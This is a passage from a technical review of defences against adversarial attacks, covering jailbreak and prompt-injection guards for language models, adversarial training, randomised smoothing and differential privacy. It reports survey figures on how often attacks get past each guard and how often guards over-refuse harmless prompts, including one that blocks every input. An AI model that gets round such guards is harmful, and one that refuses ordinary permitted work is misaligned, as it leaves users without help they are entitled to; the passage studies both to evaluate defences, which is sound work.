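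In the eleven earlier evaluations covered by the audit, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Precision also depended on the choice of harmless sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they all looked suspicious. A published precision figure therefore means little without the attack rate and a description of the harmless examples.

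### Security and cost on one plot

A defence that blocks every input stops every attack, so the share of harmful inputs it blocks is not enough to judge it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) makes this point about a guard that blocked 99 of 100 harmful inputs, and recommends subtracting the share of harmless inputs a guard blocks from the share of harmful inputs it blocks. For that guard, the difference was more than 80 percentage points with ordinary harmless inputs, but only about 20 with harmless inputs chosen to be difficult.

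Subtraction treats a blocked customer and a missed attack as equally bad, which they seldom are. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring security and cost at the same time and plotting them against each other. In their example, each defence is a point on a plot of accuracy against robustness. A defence can be ruled out if another available one is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining defences form the Pareto front. The plot cannot rank two defences on the front, because each is better on one measure and worse on the other.

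A guard tested in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) shows both situations. The guard grades the actions that an agent proposes, and the operator chooses the grade at which it blocks them. With a lenient setting, 19.6% of attacks succeeded and the guard blocked 3.6% of harmless tasks. With a strict setting, 3.2% of attacks succeeded but the guard blocked 14.6% of harmless tasks, so neither setting was better on both measures. A later version, also on the strict setting, let through 2.8% of attacks and blocked 12.5% of harmless tasks, improving on the strict original in both.

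The survey by Mia and colleagues allows the same comparison across 16 defences. They tested each one with two small language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. The attack success figures are averages over nine published attacks, each tried on 50 harmful requests to Llama. The table gives a selection.

| Defence | What it does | Over-refusal, Qwen | Over-refusal, Llama | Attack success rate, Llama | Seconds per request, Llama |
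|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.4% | 8.0% | 34.0% | 14 |
| Self Eval | Has a language model judge whether the exchange is safe | 4.4% | 5.2% | 17.8% | 14 |
| SafeProbing | Probes the model for safety signals while it generates the answer | 7.6% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 16 |
| SmoothLLM | Tries randomly altered copies of the prompt | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 59 |
| Aligner | Has a second model rewrite unsafe answers | 6.8% | 16.4% | 4.2% | 93 |
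| PARDEN | Asks the model to repeat its answer and treats failure as a warning | 50.0% | 17.6% | 5.3% | 123 |
| Self-Reminder | Repeats the safety instructions to the model | 4.8% | 22.0% | 6.4% | 15 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the prompt before it reaches the model | 18.8% | 33.2% | 0.7% | 41 |
| Erase-and-Check | Removes parts of the prompt and checks what is left | 2.8% | 46.8% | 21.1% | 19 |
| JBShield | Adjusts safety-related activations inside the model | 39.6% | 87.6% | 3.6% | 11 |
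| Prompt Guard | Screens the prompt with a classifier | 100% | 100% | 0% | 14 |

Prompt Guard stopped every attack and refused every harmless prompt in the test set. This may be due to how the researchers set up the filter, and it does not show that Prompt Guard would refuse all ordinary traffic. Judged only by the attacks it stopped, Prompt Guard would be the best defence in the survey. It also used only 139 tokens per request with Qwen, compared with 2,286 for the undefended system, because it never produced an answer.

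Overall accuracy does not show the problem clearly either. Prompt Guard's accuracy was 44.4%, the same as the share of harmful prompts in the test set (200 out of 450). If 90% of the prompts had been harmful, the same filter would have been 90% accurate.

Five of the 16 defences tested with Llama are on the Pareto front for over-refusal and attack success: Self Eval, SafeProbing, Aligner, Paraphrase and Prompt Guard. Prompt Guard is there because it was the only defence to stop every attack, so being on the front does not make a defence usable. Defences on the front can also differ too little to matter, as when Self Eval wrongly refused 13 prompts and SafeProbing 16.

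SafeProbing is the most attractive of the five defences on these figures. Compared with no defence, it cut successful attacks from 34.0% to 5.1%, did not increase over-refusal and added about two seconds to the response time. With Qwen, however, it tripled over-refusal and nearly doubled the response time. Erase-and-Check's over-refusal rate varied even more, from 2.8% with Qwen to 46.8% with Llama. A defence's effects on over-refusal and response time therefore depend on the model it is used with. Adaptive attacks may also succeed more often than the attacks measured here.

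Mia and colleagues also combine security, utility and efficiency into one score out of 100. With Llama, the system without any defence came second with 96.5, although a third of the attacks had succeeded against it. The security part of the score leaves out the nine attacks and instead uses XSTest's plainly harmful prompts, which Llama usually refuses by itself.

### How much accuracy a defence is worth

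A single figure can still help if it comes from the operator's own costs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one, meaning a model with an integrated defence that makes it harder to fool but less accurate. They use these quantities:

- A is the clean accuracy of the ordinary model, and z is the accuracy lost by making it robust.
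- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error, and c_a is the cost of an error on an attack.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The robust model makes errors at the same rate, 1 − A + z, on attacks and on clean inputs. The two models cost the same when

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z).

Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

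c_a·p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z.

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on ordinary inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = p·c_a·A / (p·c_a + (1 − p)·c_n).

One of the simplified equations that Raff and colleagues print is missing a z, and another has a minus sign where there should be a plus. Their starting equation and worked example are correct. The example assumes that the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and both kinds of error count equally. The robust model is then worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means its accuracy must be above 94.05%.

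If an error on an attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the limit rises to about 48 points. Few operators would want a model that had lost that much accuracy, because it would be wrong more than half the time. At that ratio, almost any realistic loss of accuracy is worth accepting to stop the attacks.

The assumption about the robust model is generous. An attacker chooses inputs that are likely to fool it, so it will probably do worse on attacks than on clean inputs. Suppose instead that a share s of attacks still succeeds. The cost of attacks on the robust model becomes c_a·p·s, and the limit becomes

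z = p·c_a(1 − s) / ((1 − p)·c_n).

The table compares the two formulas for a model with 95% clean accuracy. The lower attack share comes from the example of 10 million requests.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an error on an attack, relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss, Raff and colleagues' assumption | Largest acceptable loss if half of attacks still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
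| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.95 points | 0.51 points |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 48 points | 51 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.001 points | 0.0005 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.095 points | 0.05 points |

In the second row, the limit is slightly higher when half of the attacks succeed, because a model that has lost 48 points would, under Raff and colleagues' assumption, fail on 53% of attacks.

Neither formula includes the extra cost of training. Raff and colleagues add it as an amount D for each prediction. If all errors cost the same and their original assumption about attacks holds, the robust model saves money only if an error costs more than D / (pA − z). For example, if the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy and the extra training costs one cent per prediction, each error has to cost more than $2.22.

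An operator can measure A on labelled data, and can measure z by training a robust model, though by then it has already spent much of the money. The other quantities are harder to measure. The cost of an error on an attack depends on what the attacker does with it. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model should have refused. An honest borrower may return the money, or a court may recover it, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. It is hard to measure s because tests only show how often the attacks in the test succeed.

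The attack share p is often the least certain quantity. Raff and colleagues estimate how common different attacks are, but say these values rest partly on their own judgement. They recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which puts a probable ceiling on p. If auditors check 1,000 predictions and find no attacks, they can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.3%. If an attack error counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one and half of attacks still succeed, that ceiling allows a loss of up to 15 points, a range too wide to be of much use. To establish that attacks are rarer than 1 in 100,000, the auditors would have to check about 300,000 predictions without finding an attack, and be able to recognise attacks that had fooled the model.

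## Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

To use the break-even formula in the previous section, an operator needs a figure for z, the accuracy lost by making a model robust. Among integrated defences, researchers have measured this loss most often for adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs with their correct labels. Most of the measurements come from image classification, where a small change to an input is easy to define.

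### The search and the update

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of the training as

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The attacker adds a change δ to x, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make.

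For images, S usually contains every change that alters no colour value by more than a fixed amount ε, the perturbation limit, so the attacker can alter every pixel, but only slightly. Colour values run from 0 to 255. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 8, written 8/255.

Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. The inner half (the "max") is a search for the permitted change that raises the loss most. Starting from a random change, the training program calculates which way to move each colour value to raise the loss. It takes a small step in that direction and brings any value that has passed the limit back within it. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps for CIFAR-10.

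The outer half (the "min") is ordinary training on the altered images, in which the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The program then has to search for the worst changes again, because the ones it found for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones.

Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, so seven steps and an update take roughly eight times as much as the update alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown at more than ten times, though they mention newer algorithms that need very little more computation than ordinary training.

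A search that is too crude can ruin the defence. When Mądry and colleagues used a single step with a large limit, the network learned to handle only the narrow range of changes that step produced. It did poorly on ordinary images and did not resist the longer search at all. Adversarial training also failed on very small networks, which ended up giving the same answer to every input, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

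A large network trained with the seven-step search had a clean accuracy of 87.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. In return, it classified 45.8% of images correctly under the strongest attack tested. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and accuracy under attack was 89.3%.

The 45.8% accuracy was measured against an attacker with full access to the model. Accuracy was 64.2% when Mądry and colleagues prepared the attack on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they prepared it on an undefended copy. All of these figures come from testing, so a better search might find changes that these attacks missed. Only a defence with a mathematical guarantee can rule that out.

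### Adjusting the balance

Zhang and colleagues split the errors of a model under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between two answers that a permitted change can push them across. One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61%, so its natural error was 15.08% and its robust error was 43.39%. The difference, 28.31%, was its boundary error.

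Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

min_f E[ L(f(X), Y) + (1/λ) · max_{X′} L(f(X), f(X′)) ],

where f(X) is the model's output for the input X, Y is the correct label and X′ is any version of X within the limit. The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs. The second penalises any difference between the output for an input and the output for its altered version, whether or not either is right. Developers set the weight 1/λ to choose how much the second term counts.

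The table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues changed this weight for a fairly small network on CIFAR-10.

| Weight on robustness (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

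With a larger network and a weight of 1, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy. The model from Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under a similar attack. TRADES did better on both measures, so at least some of the accuracy the earlier model lost was due to its training method.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case in which no training method can avoid the loss. Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and has two kinds of features:

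- One reliable feature equals the correct class with probability p and the opposite class otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η times the class, where η is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature points to the right class only 51% of the time, but the average of them all does so 99.9% of the time, because the random variation mostly cancels out. If p is 0.95, a classifier trained for high clean accuracy should therefore use the weak features.

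An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the average of the weak features from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes them look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The same change barely affects the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1.

In 5% of ordinary inputs, the reliable feature points to the wrong class and the weak features to the right one. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on only 1% of inputs, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. After the attack, the reliable feature is right and the weak features are wrong in 95% of inputs. The classifier cannot tell these conflicts from the ordinary ones, so it follows the reliable feature, and is therefore correct, in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs.

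In the other 5% of attacked inputs, all the features point to the wrong class. The classifier could get some of these right only by making errors on ordinary inputs without a conflict, which would be a worse use of its 1%. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

| Clean accuracy, with p = 0.95 | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
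| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has the accuracies in the last row. Giving up four points of clean accuracy can therefore add 76 points of robust accuracy, a trade many operators would accept. Tsipras and colleagues also show that, in this example, ordinary training gives a standard linear classifier over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives it 95% on both.

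More data would not help, because even someone who knew the exact probabilities could not do better. But the result holds only if the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and an attacker can reverse all the weak features without affecting the reliable one.

### Is the conflict inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether real images resemble this example. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images do not. They measured how far apart images of different classes are in four datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

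| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs in broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every dataset the distance is more than twice the limit. An image that an attacker alters within the limit therefore stays closer to its original than to any image of another class in the dataset.

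Yang and colleagues prove that whenever classes are separated like this, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap, and the attacker can make changes that are large compared with the distance between the class averages.

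The proof has a practical gap because, to find the nearest class, the classifier would need to know every image that could belong to each class, including those nobody has taken. Yang and colleagues accept that distances in a finite dataset do not prove that perfect accuracy is possible on all future images. Separation is also a fairly weak condition. A set of very different images with arbitrary labels would meet it, but nobody could learn to label new images from that set.

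Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's models may get some of their accuracy from fragile features. Training that stops a model from using those features would then make it less accurate.

Other proofs of a trade-off have their own conditions. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) considers classes whose members follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around a centre. If two such classes are equally common, the same boundary is best for both clean and robust accuracy. If one class is more common, the best boundary for clean accuracy differs from the best one for robust accuracy, however much data or computing power the developer has. The result assumes that the classes overlap, as normal distributions always do.

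*A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) makes far fewer assumptions. For any classifier, the sum of the clean error and the robust error is at least the share of inputs whose classification a permitted change can alter. So if every highly accurate classifier has many inputs near its decision boundaries, robustness requires giving up some accuracy. Bahmani does not show that this condition holds for photographs, and warns against generalising from simple models of data.

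Another explanation is too little data. Dobriban and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues on two equally common classes whose centres are far apart. A single training example can be enough to build an accurate classifier in this setting, but that classifier may have low robust accuracy. Robustness can therefore need more data than accuracy does, though again this result applies only to idealised data.

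The experiments by Yang and colleagues fit this explanation, because their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network met the goal on its training images but not on new ones. It classified 99.8% of the training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones. Under attack the difference was larger, with about 93% of training images and 44% of new ones classified correctly.

They then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it memorising examples. With one setting of TRADES, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With another setting, on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy by about 2 points and robust accuracy by about 8. The networks were still less accurate on clean images than networks trained in the ordinary way.

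In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images to reduce the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested a version without those images, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 83.9% and 85.1%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training. Because it left out the extra images, this is a poor test of whether more data would help.

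These results show that robustness must reduce accuracy on some kinds of data but need not on others. Nobody has proved which kind photographs are. In their US taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off inherent, which is more than the proofs establish. Either way, an operator who chooses a robust model now loses some accuracy.

### What the leading models give up

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of models that resist altered images. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced it, describes its standard test, AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks. Some use full access to the model and others use only its answers. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks, which may expose weaknesses that a fixed test misses.

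*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on the leaderboard, the newest of which dated from 2024, with undefended ones. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy of the leader | Robust accuracy of the leader | Best undefended accuracy | Average loss against a similar undefended network, all entries |
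|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

The last column comes closest to measuring z, because it compares networks with the same or a similar architecture. The best undefended models often have quite different designs from the defended ones, so some of their lead is unrelated to robustness. Many of the architectures used for the two CIFAR datasets have no published undefended result, so Bunzel substituted the most closely related architecture. The average accuracy losses for exact matches alone are 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 and 14.0 for CIFAR-100.

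Even the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack, so s, the share of attacks that still succeed, would be about 0.25 in the previous section's second formula.

Both clean and robust accuracy have improved. On an early copy of RobustBench's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, from about the end of 2020, the CIFAR-10 leader had 91.10% clean and 65.87% robust accuracy. The method of Mądry and colleagues had 87.14% and 44.04%, and an undefended network had 94.78% and 0.00%.

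The same list shows why a defence that barely lowers clean accuracy deserves suspicion. One entry kept 93.79% clean accuracy but had 0.26% robust accuracy, and another had 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The TRADES model's robust accuracy was 53.08% here, compared with 56.61% in its developers' tests.

### More data, larger networks and newer methods

Two entries on the 2020 list, both from October, have the same architecture. The one trained only on CIFAR-10 had 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. The one trained with extra data led the list, with 91.10% clean and 65.87% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was about 6 points higher and its robust accuracy about 9 points higher, as the data-shortage explanation would predict.

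However, extra data can also help an undefended model, so the accuracy gap between it and an adversarially trained model may not shrink. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a few MNIST digits, adversarial training raised clean accuracy. As they added more digits, the undefended model overtook the adversarially trained one.

As networks get larger, their robustness seems to improve more than their clean accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports measurements of RobustBench's ImageNet models on 1,000 images. Three of these models are different sizes of the same basic design, XCiT.

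| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 26 million | 74.5% | 43.1% |
| XCiT-M12 | 46 million | 75.3% | 47.0% |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 million | 75.8% | 49.6% |

Having four times as many weights raised robust accuracy by 6.5 points but clean accuracy by only 1.3, a gain small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 1,000. A network's design can matter as much as its size. ConvNeXt-T with a modified first stage, a different type of network, had 50.1% robust accuracy with 29 million weights, although its clean accuracy was lower, at 73.4%.

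The leaders in Bunzel's table all use *MeanSparse* (2024), a step applied after adversarial training. It suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, which an attacker could otherwise exploit. It raised robust accuracy in every leading model its developers tried it on.

Newer results are mixed on whether clean and robust accuracy can rise together. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that both rose on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. But in one set of its results, clean accuracy fell by 1.41% while accuracy under attack rose by up to 5.09%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that robust accuracy rose by 4.99% for a small CIFAR-10 network, with a modest loss of clean accuracy, which it describes as a common trade-off. Both papers tested networks much smaller than the CIFAR-10 leader,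 so it isn't clear that their gains would carry over to the best models.

### Losses that fall on some classes

An average loss of a few points can hide a much larger loss in one class. The case of unequal classes studied by Dobriban and colleagues shows how. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, nine out of ten belong to a common class centred on −1, and the rest belong to a rare class centred on +1. Both classes have a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can shift any input by 0.5. The best boundary for clean accuracy is then at 1.1 and the best for robust accuracy is at 2.2, which gives these results:

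| Boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, common class | Clean accuracy, rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean accuracy | 93.0% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 46.1% |
| Best for robust accuracy | 91.1% | 90.1% | 99.9% | 11.6% |

Overall clean accuracy falls by only two points, but the classifier now misses most of the rare class. If the rare class were fraudulent payments, the robust classifier would be nearly useless for catching them. Adversarial training moves the boundary because protecting many common inputs counts for more than classifying a few rare ones correctly.

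A classifier can sometimes make fewer errors under attack by never predicting one of the classes. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three classes in a row, where the middle class makes up 30% of inputs. A classifier that never predicts the middle class makes fewer errors under attack than the classifier with the best clean accuracy.

These calculations use idealised classes, so they do not show how large the differences are for photographs. But they give an operator good reason to compare clean accuracy class by class before adopting a robust model. Yang and colleagues also point out that errors in a very small class may go unnoticed in overall test accuracy.

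### Changes outside the limit

Adversarial training prepares a model for the changes in S. The stickers on the stop sign in the first section are not in S, because they alter a few pixels by far more than 8. S also excludes rotating an image or bending it slightly. Yang and colleagues say the usual limits cover only a small portion of possible attacks, and that driving a car would need much broader robustness.

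Adversarial training sometimes protects a model a little beyond the attacks used in training. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST model against changes limited in total size instead of per pixel, and it kept much of its accuracy. But when they raised the per-pixel limit above the one used in training, its accuracy soon dropped sharply.

Developers could train with a larger limit, but Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy declines as the limit grows. Similarly, CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard trained for a milder limit, which restricts the total size of the change, lose an average of 3.5 points against a similar undefended network, compared with 7.6 points at 8/255. The limit also cannot usefully exceed half of the colour range. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than that can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could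 recognise it.

Outside image classification, it is harder to say what S, the set of allowed changes, should contain. A spammer can add twenty words to a message, and a phisher can change a page's whole layout and still convince a person. The developer has to guess which changes an attacker will make, and training against those changes lowers clean accuracy whether or not the guess is right.

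## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Randomised smoothing and differential privacy come with proofs that, within stated limits, hold against any attack, which adversarial training does not. Randomised smoothing protects a classifier against small changes to its inputs, and differential privacy protects the records that a model learned from. The developer chooses how strong each guarantee is, and researchers have measured the accuracy lost at different strengths.

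### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, the wrapper from the first section, runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the leading answer is not clearly ahead of the runner-up, the wrapper abstains, giving no answer. For an image, the noise changes every colour value. It follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the developer chooses the standard deviation, σ.

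Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. Suppose the classifier gives the leading answer on a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up on a share p_B. The vote then stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

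R, the *certified radius*, measures the total size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could make a change of 0.64 by altering one colour value by 163 levels out of 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each.

The proof works because an attacker can only move the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. After a small move, the new cloud still overlaps most of the old one, so most of the votes stay the same. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from a given move. Even with that classifier, after a change of size d the leading answer keeps at least

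Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

of the votes. In the example, a change of 0.3 leaves the leading answer with at least 75%. A change of 0.64 could leave it with only 50%, which is no longer a majority.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of the input to find the likely top class, then another 100,000 to set a cautious lower limit on p_A. They assigned all the remaining probability to the runner-up. The calculated radius has at most a 0.1% chance of being too large.

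An operator can also calculate the radius for an image that an attacker may already have altered. If the attacker's change was smaller than the radius, the vote would have given the original image the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the proof only shows that the attacker's change did not affect it.

### More noise, less accuracy

For the same share of votes, doubling the noise level σ doubles the certified radius. But more noise hides more of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy ImageNet photographs to reduce this loss of accuracy.

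In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) removed most of the noise before classification with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. They used an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier without retraining either, so their defence works entirely at run time.

A diffusion model sometimes restores the wrong object when an image is very noisy. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the classifier further on restored images, leaving out those that no longer showed the right object. This changed about 1% of the classifier's weights, so their defence is partly integrated.

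The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Jang and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 71.9% (81.1%) |
| 1 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 60.1% (77.0%) |
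| 2 | 19% (44%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 39.4% (66.2%) |

For a radius of 2, Cohen and colleagues list a σ of 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57%. This seems to be a slip, because with that much noise, 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 1.9, even if every copy gets the same answer. Both later papers give 44%, as in the table.

The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used was 88.6% accurate without the defence. The defence therefore lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 percentage points for a radius of 0.5, 11.5 points for a radius of 1 and 28.6 points for a radius of 2.

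The break-even calculation for robust models lacked an upper limit on s, the share of attacks that still succeed. A certificate provides that limit, which tests cannot do. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy is 71.1%, so s is at most about 29% if attackers stay within that radius. If 1 in 100 inputs is an attack, losing 5.8 points of accuracy is worthwhile once an error on an attack does about eight times as much harm as an ordinary error. This calculation leaves out the cost of computing.

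The guarantee also covers much smaller changes than those used to test adversarial training. The most robust ImageNet model on the RobustBench leaderboard had 62% robust accuracy when an attacker could change every colour value by 4 levels. On a standard ImageNet picture, which has about 150,000 colour values, that can add up to a change of about 6. Jang and colleagues certified a similar share of images, 60%, but only for changes of up to 1.

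### The number of model calls

A vote over 100 noisy copies of an image needs 100 runs of the classifier. Cohen and colleagues did this in 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the wrapper abstained on 12% of ordinary images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Calculating the certified radius used 100,000 copies and took 110 seconds per image.

An operator does not need to calculate the radius for every image, because the smaller vote is enough to give an answer. An attacker may still be able to make the wrapper abstain with a change slightly smaller than the radius. If the system has to give an answer, as in a car, an abstention could itself be a successful attack.

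The diffusion model adds computation, since it has to process every copy too. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) claims better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation that diffusion-based methods need.

Classifying a single noisy copy of the input gives a weaker guarantee. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) showed that a change of size d can then raise the error rate by at most 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. If d and σ are both 0.5, the limit is 38 percentage points. One of their CIFAR-10 models had a clean accuracy of 82% and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against changes of 0.5. Pinot and colleagues argue that their result challenges the idea that robustness conflicts with accuracy. However, the noise itself lowers accuracy, and their result only limits how much further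 an attack can lower it.

Some networks provide a certificate without noise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. If the leading answer is far enough ahead, no small change to the image can overturn it. The certificate is deterministic and takes one run of the network. With 2 billion weights, the network had a clean accuracy of 41.0% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1. Jang and colleagues certified nearly three times as many images at that radius, but needed 10,000 noisy copies of each.

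### Smoothing for language models

Words are harder to smooth than colour values, because a word cannot change by a small amount. SmoothLLM, one of the defences in the survey by Mia and colleagues, randomly alters copies of the prompt instead. With Llama, it stopped fewer than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and each request took about four times as long. These are test results, and the formula for R does not apply to altered text.

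The original method can work if a language model's input includes numbers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to measurements of network traffic and takes a vote over 20 copies, so each decision needs 20 runs of the classifier. The detector resisted more attacks than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. Part of this difference is because the test counted only inputs that the detector had classified correctly before the attack. The attacks were also developed against a different model, so an attacker with access to the detector might do better.

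### Hiding a single training record

Differential privacy defends against attacks on the privacy of training data, such as finding out whether a certain patient's record was in it. Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. A training procedure is differentially private if it would produce nearly the same model with or without any one record, so nobody can learn much about that record from the model.

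The procedure has to involve chance, so the definition compares probabilities. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a very small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The previous section used ε and δ differently, to describe changes to an input.

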